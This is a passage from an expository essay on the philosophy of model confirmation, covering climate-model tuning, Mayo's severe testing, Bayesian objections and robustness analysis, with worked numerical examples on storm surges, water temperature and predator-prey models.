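Use-novelty matters in cross-validation, because each test uses a point that played no part in that round of fitting. Akaike's method reuses the calibration data but applies a penalty for doing so. Yet both methods use every point both to calibrate and to compare the families, which Worrall's rule forbids. Steele and Werndl therefore reached a more qualified conclusion in 2016 than in 2013. None of the main accounts of confirmation fully supports Worrall's position, and how much use-novelty matters depends on which account a scientist adopts. Mayo (2014),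 who takes an error-statistical approach and judges a test by whether it would have exposed a mistake, also counts some hypotheses as well tested by the data used to build them.

Both methods assume that new data will come from the same process as the old, which is doubtful for a changing climate. Some statisticians also prefer not to select a small model. *To select or not to select?* (2026), a post introducing a longer paper, argues that when selecting a simpler model helps, the larger one may have given too much prior probability to implausible predictions. It recommends large models with better priors.

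### Frisch on successful prediction

*Model Tuning and Predictivism* (Frisch 2014) rejects both the ban on using the same data to tune a model and to confirm it, and the view that tuning is simply hypothesis testing. Frisch defends a weak predictivism, the view that a successful prediction sometimes confirms a model more than a fit to data its makers already had, including when the model has been tuned.

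Suppose, for illustration, that a model has so many adjustable parameters that it could be tuned to fit the data well 95 percent of the time if its physics were sound and 90 percent of the time if it were faulty. A good fit then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. Suppose the model is also used to predict something it was not tuned to, which a sound model would get right 80 percent of the time and a faulty one 40 percent. A correct prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Steele and Werndl could accept this calculation, and Frisch himself puts his thesis in Bayesian terms, so the two sides are closer than they seem. Calibration was informative in the surge example because no value of a can turn a straight line into a curve. A climate model with dozens of adjustable parameters is far more flexible, so Frisch's emphasis on prediction is the safer guide for such a model.

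### Tuning a model to the warming record

In *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012), Mauritsen and colleagues described how they adjusted the energy balance and temperature of the Max Planck Institute's climate model. The choice of parameters was quite ambiguous, and they presented three plausible versions of the model, each tuned differently. The tuning affected the model's climate sensitivity (its eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide) less than they had expected.

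Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*, report that after the team corrected some programming errors in the next version, its sensitivity doubled to about 7 degrees, because low tropical clouds now disappeared quickly as the model warmed. The old version, with half that sensitivity, had already warmed more than the real Earth in the twentieth century, so the developers aimed for about 3 degrees. A full test took weeks or months, so they estimated the sensitivity overnight by running the atmosphere alone above a sea surface 4 degrees warmer. The most effective change was to mix the air in shallow clouds more strongly with the air around them. The finished model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 degrees and closely matched the observed warming.

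This match doesn't show that the model would have reproduced the warming without tuning. The developers would have rejected a version whose sensitivity stayed near 7 degrees, so a good match was likely whether or not the model represented clouds correctly. The model's sensitivity of 2.8 degrees is also not an independent estimate of the Earth's, because the target reflected what the team already believed in 2014. According to a post on RealClimate, the evidence against a sensitivity as high as 7 degrees justifies ruling it out, but tuning a model to a specific value within the accepted range is not justified. Mauritsen and Roeckner reply to this kind of worry that their real target was the temperature record, and that they changed the sensitivity only to match it.

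The temperature record can still count against some alternatives. In a much simpler model with two layers, a sensitivity of 7 degrees was combined with more than twice the cooling from aerosols, the small particles that reflect sunlight and alter clouds. The total warming came out about right, but its timing was harder to match, and temperatures from the 1960s to the early 2000s were too low.

Modelling centres disagree about whether to use past warming in this way. In Hourdin and colleagues' survey, 35 percent of respondents rated it very important or decisive in developing their models, while 30 percent would not consider it. RealClimate disputes the claim that nearly every group tunes precisely to the twentieth-century record, because simulated warming over the century ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 degrees in one generation of models.

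### How a wrong value hides a missing process

Hourdin and colleagues give an approximate formula for warming under a steadily growing influence on the climate. In simplified notation it is

T = F/r,

where F is the extra heating in watts per square metre and r is the heat that escapes to space or enters the deep ocean for each degree of warming. Suppose greenhouse gases have added 2.6 watts, aerosols have removed 0.8, and r is really 2.0. The Earth has then warmed by 1.8/2.0 = 0.9 degrees. A modeller who leaves out aerosols can still match this figure by setting r to 2.9. Her model has a structural fault, a missing process, and calibration has hidden it by giving r the wrong value.

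The fault appears when conditions change. If the heating from greenhouse gases rises to 5 watts and cleaner air removes the aerosols, the real warming is 2.5 degrees, but her model gives 1.7. A rival who overstates the aerosol cooling at 1.25 watts can match the past by setting r to 1.5, but will then predict 3.3 degrees. A good match can also keep modellers from looking for the fault. Mauritsen and Roeckner recall that their institute long saw no reason to include the effects of aerosols on clouds, because the simulated past warming looked reasonable without them.

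Sometimes a parameter's value suggests that calibration is hiding an error. A model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in the United States warmed too little over the twentieth century because its aerosols strongly cooled the climate by changing the clouds. Hourdin and colleagues report that researchers could make the warming more realistic by lowering the size at which cloud droplets turn to rain, but they had to set it below the values that observations support. Because the improved global temperature depended on an unrealistic droplet size, the change probably compensated for an error elsewhere in the model.

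Automated tuning can make such compensation more likely, because a program that searches many parameters at once may find a combination that fits a few chosen observations but gets the physics wrong. Because climate models are slow to run, statisticians often search with an emulator, a fast statistical model trained on a limited number of runs. A more cautious method, history matching, repeatedly rules out unacceptable parameter values instead of looking for the best ones. In the surge example, rejecting every value whose prediction for any storm is off by more than a metre would rule out three of the eight values but neither family. Someone still has to decide how large a miss to tolerate, and that depends on the size of the model's structural error, which Hourdin and colleagues call poorly understood and difficult to quantify.

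## Severe tests

If developers tune a climate model until it matches past warming, the match is weak evidence that its clouds are right, because a model with faulty clouds would probably have matched too. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has turned this kind of reasoning into a general account of evidence. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for data to support a claim:

- The claim agrees with the data.
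- If the claim were false, it would very probably not have agreed with them so well.

A claim that meets both conditions has passed a severe test, and the probability in the second condition is the severity with which it passed. Mayo takes the word from Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try hard to refute their theories but never defined severity in a way that statisticians could use.

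### The temperature of the water

Mayo (2018), in *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests*, imagines an accident at a water plant. After repairing the cooling system, the staff need to know whether the water the plant discharges has a mean temperature above 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Anything above 153 would be an emergency for the ecosystem. They take 100 readings at random times. Single readings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the mean has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1 degree. The staff decide beforehand to treat a mean of 152 or more as a sign that the water is too hot, and they get exactly 152.

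Let μ be the true mean temperature. The severity of the claim that μ is above some value m is the probability of a sample mean no higher than 152 if μ were only m:

severity = P(sample mean ≤ 152, if μ = m) = Φ(152 − m),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point z standard deviations above its mean. If the water were cooler than m, a mean below 152 would be even more likely, so m itself is the hardest case.

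| Claim | Severity |
|---|---|
| μ is above 150 | 0.977 |
| μ is above 151 | 0.841 |
| μ is above 152 | 0.5 |
| μ is above 153 | 0.159 |

The readings are therefore good evidence that the water is above 150 degrees, but not that there is an emergency. Water at 153 degrees would have given a higher mean 84 percent of the time.

Now suppose the mean had been 151, which is too low to raise the alarm. The staff would be wrong to announce that the water is at 150 degrees or below, because that claim has a severity of only 0.16. Water at exactly 150 degrees gives a mean above 151 only 16 percent of the time, so the test had little chance of producing a result that fit the claim worse. But the staff could say with a severity of 0.977 that the water is no hotter than 153 degrees.

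### Power and posterior probability

A test's power against a given temperature is the probability that it will raise the alarm if the water is that hot. The power against 153 degrees is 0.841. A test with high power against 153 degrees may also raise the alarm often when the water is cooler, so an alarm can be weak evidence that the water is at least that hot. Similarly, a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone burns toast is very good at detecting house fires, but hearing it is weak evidence of a fire. The severity of "above 153" is 1 − 0.841, or 0.159.

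Power also stays the same whatever the readings are. If the mean had been 155, the severity of "above 153" would have been 0.977, but the power against 153 would still have been 0.841. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, trace long-standing confusion about statistical tests to this difference between probabilities calculated before the data come in and the conclusions people draw afterwards.

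*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* disputes the idea that severity is just power with a cut-off that moves with the data. It adds that severity does not converge unless the threshold for accepting a claim depends on the sample size. Suppose the water is at exactly 150 degrees. However many readings the staff take, the severity of "above 150" is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so if they accept every claim with a severity over 0.95, they will wrongly accept this one 5 percent of the time.

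Severity measures how well these readings have tested a claim, not how probable the claim is. A commenter on Mayo's post objected that severity and probability are equal in this example for a Bayesian who starts with a flat prior, which treats all temperatures as equally likely. Mayo replied that the numbers agree but their interpretations differ. With another prior, the numbers differ too. Suppose that records of earlier repairs suggest a temperature near 150, with a standard deviation of 1. Combining these records with the readings gives a probability of 0.5 that the water is above 151. The severity of that claim is still 0.841, because the records are not part of the test.

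### Testing a simulation for one error at a time

According to Mayo's *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (2004), we have good evidence that an error is absent if a test did not detect it but very probably would have if it were present. Parker (2008), in *Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens*, applies Mayo's philosophy to simulation results and argues that it could significantly improve how modellers evaluate their programs. For a surge model, this means testing claims about particular errors, such as the claim that the grid is fine enough or that the program's bias is small, rather than the model as a whole. Forecasters can severely test an adequacy hypothesis in the same way.

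With steps of a tenth of a second, the program for the falling body gave a speed of 9.38 metres per second after one second. Suppose a programmer claims that the error from the steps is less than 0.1. This error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step, so if it were 0.1 or more, halving the step would change the answer by at least about 0.05. The answer changes by only 0.02, so the claim has passed a severe test. The test only checks the error from the steps, so a program with twice the true friction would also have passed.

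Detecting other errors requires data. Suppose a storm-surge program's errors in predicting the peak have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, and that over nine storms it has overestimated the peak by 5 centimetres on average. The standard error is 30/√9 = 10 centimetres. The claim that the program's long-run average overestimate is less than 20 centimetres then has a severity of Φ(1.5), or 0.93, and the claim that it is less than 10 centimetres has a severity of 0.69.

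These figures hold only if nobody tuned the program to the nine storms. If the developers had adjusted the wind drag until the average error was this small, the severity would be close to zero.

### How severely scientists have tested climate models

Joel Katzav argued in 2011 that severe tests play only a limited role in assessing climate predictions and should play a larger one. Curry (2011) quotes his article at length in *Should we assess climate model predictions in light of severe tests?* Katzav notes that the fourth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change based confidence in models on their physics and on how well they simulate the observed climate. He objects that a close match between a simulation and the data does not show that the test was severe, because the modellers may have fitted the model to those data.

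He uses Popper's definition, on which a test is severe if background knowledge makes failure likely. The models in the fourth report simulated the warming of the late twentieth century well, so he did not expect that period to challenge the next generation of models. The warming of the late 1930s and early 1940s would be a more severe test, because the fourth report's models simulated it less well. He also thinks severe tests are easier to devise in a mature science. Scientists can test a climate prediction only by combining it with other assumptions. If they have not established those assumptions independently, a failed test may not count against the prediction.

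Later evidence addresses part of his complaint. The RealClimate post *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) describes a study by Hausfather and colleagues of projections published since the 1970s. The projections did "remarkably well" once the researchers had corrected for small errors in the projected forcings (influences on the climate such as greenhouse gases). Nobody in the 1970s could have tuned a model to the temperatures of the following decades, and a model that projected warming twice as fast would probably have missed them. The record is therefore a fairly severe test of claims about the rate of global warming, though not about regional rainfall.

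Katzav's and Mayo's definitions also differ on which tests count as severe. The Max Planck Institute's model version with a sensitivity of 7 degrees would very probably have failed to match late twentieth-century warming, even though earlier models had matched it. If nobody has tuned a model to that period, matching the warming is therefore a severe test, by Mayo's definition, of the claim that the model's sensitivity is not that high. Conversely, part of the warming around 1940 may have been a natural fluctuation, which a sound model could miss and a faulty one could match by luck. The difficulty older models had with a period is therefore only a rough guide to whether a test on that period would reveal a model's faults.

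### The price of ruling out rare failures

Severe tests become expensive when failures are rare. Suppose a forecasting system has had no failures in n independent trials that represent the conditions in which people will use it. If it fails with probability p in each trial, the probability of this perfect record is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5 percent gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

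If a system completes n trials without a failure, the statisticians' rule of three gives a 95 percent confidence bound of about 3/n on its failure rate. A system with a higher rate would have failed at least once with a probability of more than 95 percent, so the claim that the rate is below 3/n has a severity of about 0.95. Three hundred trials without a failure are enough to bound the rate at 1 percent, but a bound of one in a million takes about three million trials, or almost six years of running continuously at one trial a minute. If the system fails once, the same bound takes about 4.7 million trials.

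Smaller numbers of trials are weaker evidence than they seem. After ten thousand trials without a failure, the claim that the failure rate is below one in a million has a severity of only 1 percent. A system with ten times that failure rate would get through all ten thousand trials without a failure 90 percent of the time.

Engineers sometimes try to avoid running that many trials by using two safeguards. If each fails less than once in a thousand trials, and they fail independently, both fail together less than once in a million. About three thousand trials of each safeguard would support its one-in-a-thousand bound. But if one storm in 100,000 disables both safeguards, the joint failure rate is at least ten times the one-in-a-million bound, and three thousand trials have only a 3 percent chance of including such a storm. The engineers now have to test whether the failures are independent,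 which may be just as hard as testing the joint failure rate directly.

### Bayesian objections

Bayesians object that severity leaves out evidence from outside the test. Someone with strong evidence of this kind may be confident that a system is safe after far fewer trials. Suppose that 99 out of 100 repaired plants discharge water at 150 degrees and the other one discharges it at 153. A mean reading of exactly 152 is about 4.5 times as probable at 153 degrees as at 150. It therefore raises the odds that a plant is too hot from 1:99 to about 4.5:99, a probability of about 4 percent, even though the claim that the plant's discharge is above 150 degrees has a severity of 0.977.

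Mayo accepts a prior probability where a quantity varies with a known frequency, as it does across these plants. Otherwise she treats the quantity as fixed and assigns it no prior. She also says that severity is not meant to measure how probable a claim is. Her position is consistent, but a regulator deciding which plants to close also needs the 4 percent.

Another objection is that severity depends on the sampling plan. Suppose an engineer checks the running mean after each of ten equal batches of readings, and stops as soon as it is about two standard errors from 150 in either direction. If the water is at 150, each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one in ten checks is about 19 percent. If she were willing to go on forever, a false alarm would be certain. For Mayo, the plan therefore weakens the evidence. Many Bayesians disagree because they accept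 the likelihood principle, which implies that the evidence depends only on how probable the actual readings are under each hypothesis. They argue that if a colleague had planned the same number of readings in advance and got the same results, his evidence would be no better than hers.

Mayo answers that the researcher's method was more likely to find a difference that wasn't there. The same reasoning applies to selective reporting. A modeller who compares 20 unrelated outputs with data, each with a 5 percent chance of matching by luck, has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one match. A Bayesian could give the selected claim a low prior, but Mayo objects that selection makes the test worse rather than making the claim less believable.

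Bayesians have more protection than this suggests. If the engineer names a rival temperature in advance and the water is at 150, the chance that she will get a likelihood ratio of 20 or more in the rival's favour is at most 1 in 20, however long she continues. The bound also holds if she averages over many rival temperatures with weights she fixed in advance, contrary to Mayo's reply that it covers only two hypotheses chosen beforehand, one of which must be true. The bound fails if she chooses the rival after seeing the readings, so a regulator still needs to know how she chose it.

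Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, want to keep severity but define it in Bayesian terms. They complain that Mayo's version gives no special credit for specific predictions. In an example from Paul Meehl, one theory predicts rain on three days next month, and another names the three days. The first allows 4,060 of the roughly one billion possible patterns of wet and dry days in a 30-day month, while the second allows one, so its success is more impressive. Mayo replies that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a test, and that her second condition already requires this risk.

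They also think that a test should compare a claim with definite rivals. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90 percent of swans are white" over that rival by an infinite factor. Mayo objects that the swan does almost nothing to rule out the claim that 30 percent are white. She grants that this mistake arises in tests of two chosen hypotheses, not in Bayesian inference in general. If a Bayesian starts by treating every proportion as equally likely, seeing one white swan raises the probability that at least 90 percent are white from 10 percent to only 19 percent.

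### What would happen if the claim were false?

*Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* raises the more basic problem of how to calculate the probability of a result if the claim is false. At the water plant this is easy, because "above 151" is false only if the temperature is 151 or lower, and the probabilities come from the normal distribution. But those probabilities are only as accurate as the model of the readings. If the readings were clustered, so that 100 of them carried only as much information as 25 independent ones, the standard error would be 2 degrees and the severity of "above 150" would fall from 0.977 to 0.841.

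A commenter on Mayo's post made a similar point with a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak than the normal one. With the same standard deviation, this model makes the sample median a more precise estimate of the temperature. If the median were also 152, the severity of "above 151" would rise from 0.84 to about 0.92, with no new readings. The commenter concluded that a choice of model can "import" severity. Mayo replied that she had assumed a normal distribution to keep the example simple, and that people have to test such assumptions separately. Until then, she calls the result only an indication.

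The difficulty is greater for a whole theory, which could be false in ways that nobody has imagined. Roberts (2013), in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, asks whether Mayo's approach can work for such high-level theories. Mayo answers that scientists test theories piece by piece, and that at any stage only limited parts of a theory have passed severe tests. Her example is the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Newton's theory implied a deflection of about 0.87 arcseconds, and Einstein's implied twice that. The astronomers could test whether the deflection was greater than 0.87 arcseconds without listing every possible theory of gravity. They then had to rule out, one at a time, other explanations of the deflection that were consistent with Newton's theory. Radio observations of quasars in the 1960s provided the first stringent estimate of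 the deflection.

This works when people can state an error precisely enough to predict its effect on the data. It doesn't help when a surge program has a fault nobody has thought of. Bayesians face the same problem when they estimate how probable the evidence would be if the model were unreliable. A severe tester can at least report which faults the tests would have exposed. Forecasters who have checked the step size and the average error in nine ordinary storms can rule out a large error of either kind, but they still don't know whether the drag formula fails in winds stronger than any in those storms.

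## Robustness analysis and shared assumptions

Forecasters who have never tested a drag formula in hurricane winds can still try a different one and see whether the forecast changes. This is an example of robustness analysis, which checks whether a result persists across models with different assumptions. The population biologist Richard Levins recommended it in 1966 because any model simple enough for biologists to use was partly false. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and proposed treating one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify everything else in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, the results probably come from the shared assumption and not from the simplifications.

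In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to instruments and experiments. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) sets out Wimsatt's argument. If n methods each have a probability p of misleading us, and they go wrong independently, the probability that all of them mislead us is pⁿ. For ten methods with p at 0.2, that is about one in ten million. Wimsatt also warned of "illusory robustness". *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) explains that this arises when people presume on weak evidence that their methods are independent.

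Scientists can also learn from a result that is not robust. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures, which biologists called mesosomes. The structures appeared only with some ways of preparing the sample, so biologists concluded that the preparation had created them.

### The Volterra principle

The standard example in this literature is a model of predators and prey that Vito Volterra published in 1926. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators,

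dx/dt = rx − axy,  dy/dt = baxy − my.

The prey multiply at a rate r, and the predators die at a rate m. The parameter a measures how easily a predator catches prey, and b is the number of new predators per prey eaten. Both populations stay constant when there are x = m/(ab) prey and y = r/a predators. If r = 1, a = 0.1, and b = m = 0.5, both populations stay constant at 10.

Now suppose a farmer sprays a poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.2. This lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, so the new equilibrium has 14 prey and 8 predators. The number of prey rises even though the poison kills them, because in this model the number of prey depends on how fast the predators die, and the number of predators depends on how fast the prey multiply. The populations usually cycle around the equilibrium, but their averages over a full cycle equal the equilibrium numbers.

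The Volterra principle generalizes this result. Schupbach quotes a version in which a general poison increases the number of prey and reduces the number of predators, other things being equal. *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2012) gives a weaker version, in which the poison increases the number of prey relative to predators.

In 2008 Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman varied the model to see what the principle depends on. One way is to vary the parameters, and algebra covers all of those cases at once. A poison that kills both species at a rate p changes the equilibrium to x = (m + p)/(ab) and y = (r − p)/a, so prey increase and predators decrease for any positive parameter values, as long as p is less than r.

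One can also vary the structure of the equations. Weisberg and Reisman changed how the predators' catch depends on the number of prey and how predator births depend on the catch, and they added random fluctuations and predators that can become full. For example, suppose crowding slows the prey population's growth, so that rx becomes rx(1 − x/50), and well-fed predators catch less, so that axy becomes axy/(1 + 0.02x). The same poison then raises the prey population from 12.5 to 19.4 and lowers the predator population from 9.4 to 5.7. Finally, Weisberg and Reisman replaced the equations with a program that tracks individual animals, and the principle still held.

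It fails if the predators do not depend on the prey. Suppose that they live mainly on other food, so that

dx/dt = x(1 − x/100) − 0.1xy,  dy/dt = 2y(1 − y/5).

The poison now reduces the prey from 50 to 35 but the predators only from 5 to 4.5, so the principle depends on the link between the two species.

Every version above in which the predators depend on the prey also makes a less obvious assumption, that the growth rate per predator depends only on the number of prey. This rate is g(x) − m, where g increases with x, so the poison moves the equilibrium to the point where g(x) = m + p. That requires more prey, whatever the equation for the prey. A biologist could write a hundred different equations for the prey, and all hundred models would agree on the stronger version of the principle because they share this idealization. But suppose that predators also fight each other, which adds a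 term −0.2y² to the original predator equation. The poison then reduces the prey from 50 to 46 and the predators from 10 to 8. There are still more prey per predator than before, so the weaker version of the principle holds, but the stronger version fails.

### Orzack and Sober's objection

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that models' agreement on a result is seldom a reason to believe it. Levins's *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) restates their argument as three cases in which every model implies a result R. If scientists know that one of the models is true, R is true. If they know that all the models are false, the agreement doesn't make R true. If they don't know whether any of the models is true, the agreement doesn't prove R either.

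Scientists who use idealized models are in the second case. Ten surge programs that leave out the tide might all predict that the water will stay below the quay, and the quay could still flood at high tide.

Levins replied that the argument treats each model as simply true or false, whereas most models are partly true. He divided each model into a core C, which all the models share, and a variable part V. If C together with V₁ implies R, and C together with V₂ implies R, and so on, then

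C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) implies R.

If the variable parts cover every admissible alternative, the core C alone implies R. They usually don't, but the wider the range they cover, the more confident a biologist can be that R depends on C. Biologists use observations to choose the core and the plausible variations, and again to test the predictions.

Weisberg defended a similar view in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). He uses the term "robust theorem" for the claim that links the common core to the result, and argues that such theorems are confirmed to some degree even without direct evidence that they are true.

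This answers the second case, because a set of false models can show what follows from the part of them that is true. But it establishes only a conditional, so someone who wants to know what a poison will do in a particular orchard still needs evidence that the predators there depend on the pest. Levins's reply also requires judging that the variations cover a wide enough range, and the hundred agreeing models show how wrong that judgement can be. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, argues that Levins and Weisberg answered a complaint about lack of data, when Orzack and Sober were really concerned with how to ensure that the models are independent.

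### Assumptions that make the mathematics easier

Kuorikoski and his co-authors defend robustness analysis in economics, where modellers often replace one unrealistic assumption with another. They distinguish substantial assumptions, which describe the causes the modeller cares about, from tractability assumptions, which only make the problem solvable. In one of their examples, models predict that industry clusters in a few places when economies of scale are large, firms have market power and transport is cheap. Some models assume that transport costs rise in proportion to distance. Others assume that part of the cargo "melts" on the way, like an iceberg. Neither assumption is quite true, but both make longer journeys cost more, and industry clusters under both. Economists can therefore be more confident that the result comes from the size of transport costs and not from the formula used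 to represent them.

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that robustness analysis is "best regarded as a method of discovery rather than confirmation". Modellers never replace all their false assumptions, so they cannot rule out that one of the remaining ones produces the result. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova therefore denied that a robust theorem specifies a causal mechanism. One of their examples is Henry Horn's model of how a forest changes over time. Horn checked that his result did not depend on the false assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but he did not check other false assumptions this way.

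Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that one such check is not enough to make a theorem credible, and that nobody should believe a claim just because a set of false beliefs implies it. But they object that if a single false assumption prevented a model from representing a cause, a model with a slightly inaccurate gravitational constant would not represent gravity. On their account, confidence comes in degrees and grows as a community of modellers removes one suspect assumption after another. This is the better view of what a model needs to represent a cause.

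Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's other objection is harder to answer. They doubt that the models are independent, because economists choose assumptions that will yield the result and build most of their models within one mathematical framework. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that rival economists have an incentive to show that a result is fragile. But they concede that if a whole field never questions its core assumptions, no amount of robustness analysis will help.

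### The effect of a common flaw

A calculation shows how much a shared idealization can matter. Suppose ten surge models predict whether a storm will flood a town, and each is right 80 percent of the time, both when the town will flood and when it won't. All ten predict a flood. If their errors are independent, the probability of this agreement is 0.8¹⁰ if the town will flood and 0.2¹⁰ if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 4¹⁰, or about a million.

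Now suppose that all ten models use the same drag formula, and that there is a 10 percent chance that the formula exaggerates the effect of very strong winds so badly that every model predicts a flood whatever happens. For n models that agree, the likelihood ratio becomes

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ).

| Models that agree | Ratio if errors are independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of a common flaw |
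|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 2.0 |

A forecaster who starts with even odds should therefore be only 66 percent confident of a flood after all ten models predict one. Adding more models or making them more accurate in other respects can never raise the ratio above 10, because the flaw makes the models agree at least 10 percent of the time when H is false.

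The ratio falls after the third model because the more sound models there are, the less often they all agree. Ten sound models, each wrong one time in five, would all predict a coming flood only 11 percent of the time. If all ten do predict a flood, the drag formula is 67 percent likely to be at fault. If eight predicted a flood and two did not, the forecaster would know that this flaw was absent, and the likelihood ratio would be 4⁸/4², or about 4,000. A flaw that misled only some of the models could still produce that split, so a little disagreement isn't always reassuring. The forecaster would learn more by testing the drag formula than by running an eleventh model. If tests reduced the chance of the flaw to 1 percent, the ratio for ten agreeing models would rise from 2 to about 12.

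Orzack and Sober pointed out that models with a common core cannot be independent in the simplest sense, because the result of one makes the same result from another more likely, a difficulty James Justus also discussed in 2012. This kind of dependence can be harmless, since two good thermometers also tend to agree. The calculation requires only that, once we fix whether H is true, an error in one model doesn't change the probability of errors in the others. Schupbach argues that standard cases of robustness analysis fail this condition too. Two models of predators and prey may share all but one assumption, so if one is misleading, the other probably is too.

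### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists often rely on agreement among models. Lloyd (2014), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, cites a survey of six leading journals that found 118 articles relying on such agreement. But she adds that many climate models are variants of others. Gluck (2023), in *Robustness of Climate Models*, similarly describes sets of models that share a significant amount of code and come from overlapping groups of scientists. Climate scientists call such a set an ensemble of opportunity, because it consists of whatever models happen to exist.

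Common ancestry reduces how much a large set of models is worth. Suppose that 30 models estimate future warming with errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.2. Averaging the 30 estimates reduces the random error only as much as averaging

30/(1 + 29 × 0.2) = 4.4

independent estimates. Thousands more models of the same kind would never make the set worth more than five.

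Parker asked in 2011 whether a prediction is likely to be true when the climate models of the time agree on it. She considered several arguments that it is, including a Bayesian one and one based on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority of independent and fairly reliable voters is more reliable than a single voter. She found that climate scientists could not show that the conditions of any of these arguments held. She suggested that they aim to find a collection of models that probably includes at least one adequate for the question, and then either sample the collection completely or look for the models whose results differ most. Gluck explains that this is difficult because the existing models may be bunched together in one part of the range of plausible models, and nobody knows where that range ends.

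Lloyd defends a different use of agreement, which she calls model robustness. She considers models that share a "causal core", such as the way greenhouse gases absorb and emit energy, but differ in other respects. A 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change showed 58 simulations of twentieth-century temperatures by 14 such models, and all the simulations showed warming late in the century. Lloyd argues that this agreement supports the core, together with the match to measured temperatures and the separate evidence for the models' varied assumptions. In her view, the core in turn supports the models' other results.

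Gluck thinks Parker and Lloyd answer different questions. Parker asks whether agreement among models makes a particular prediction more likely to be true, and Lloyd asks whether a family of models describes the right causes. His example is a set of models that all predict the same winner of an election. If they are all economic models with slightly different weights for recent growth, their agreement means little. If one uses the economy, another the candidates' popularity and a third their policies, it means more. But someone who wants to predict the next election needs evidence about which of these causes influence voters.

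Lloyd's argument depends mostly on the separate evidence. Physicists can measure how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation without running a climate model, and that would be good evidence for the core even if there were only one model. The models' match to past temperatures is weaker support where modellers tuned them to those temperatures. Her argument therefore gives good reason to believe that greenhouse gases warm the Earth, but less reason to believe the models' estimates of how much.

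### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach gives up independence and starts from what scientists try to achieve when they repeat a result by other means. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant moving about in water and at first thought that the motion was peculiar to that plant's pollen. He then saw it in the pollen of other plants, and later in powdered minerals. These experiments were so similar that a flaw in one might well have been present in the next, but each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open, such as a vital force in living matter. Early in the twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin cited experiments of this kind as evidence that the motion comes from within the fluid, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

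On this account, a new means of getting a result R adds something if it discriminates between the favoured explanation H and a rival H′ that is still standing. H must strongly explain getting R again, and H′ must strongly explain not getting it. Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis h explains a fact e by

[P(h | e) − P(h | not-e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not-e)],

which runs from −1 to 1, and he requires both values to be close to 1, given the earlier results. The two explanations need not contradict each other. They also compete if accepting one leaves nothing for the other to explain.

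Suppose several models yield the Volterra principle, and a biologist considers three explanations. She gives a probability of 40 percent to the principle being true and the models representing it correctly, 40 percent to the result coming from an assumption that prey cannot hide, and 20 percent to some other fault in all the models. She then builds a model in which prey can hide, and it gives the same result. If that result was certain under the first and third explanations and impossible under the second, the probability that the principle is true rises to 40/60, or about 67 percent. Had she started with 76 percent for the first explanation and 4 percent for the second, the same result would have raised the probability only to 79 percent. Schupbach's analysis implies that agreement between models raises confidence more when the rival explanation it eliminates was plausible.

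The probability that all the models share another fault has also risen, from 20 to 33 percent, because the new model ruled out a different explanation but gave no evidence against this one.

In *Philosophy and Climate Science* (2018), Winsberg applies Schupbach's account to climate models. Suppose a simulation gives a climate sensitivity above 2 degrees. This might be an effect of the coarse grid, so scientists halve the size of the cells and run it again. It might also be an effect of the formula for clouds, so they try another one. Ryan O'Loughlin objected in 2021 that existing climate models differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which rival explanation their agreement has eliminated. This is a good reason to change one assumption at a time within a single model, which is also easier than building a new one.

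### Harris's objection

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts Schupbach's account of experiments like Brown's but argues that it fails for Winsberg's clouds. Moving molecules would explain why the grains move, but the Earth's real climate sensitivity does not by itself explain why a computer program gives a figure above 2 degrees, just as a person's weight does not explain the reading on a broken scale. So the favoured explanation has to be that the real sensitivity is above 2 degrees and that both models are adequate for finding this out, for reasons other than luck.

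The two models represent clouds in incompatible ways. According to Harris, if a scientist thinks at most one of them can be adequate, the favoured explanation has a probability of zero. If she thinks the difference between the cloud formulas doesn't matter, she expects both models to give the same result, so no rival explanation predicts that they will differ. If she is unsure which view is right, Harris argues, she still knows that either the favoured explanation or the rival is missing.

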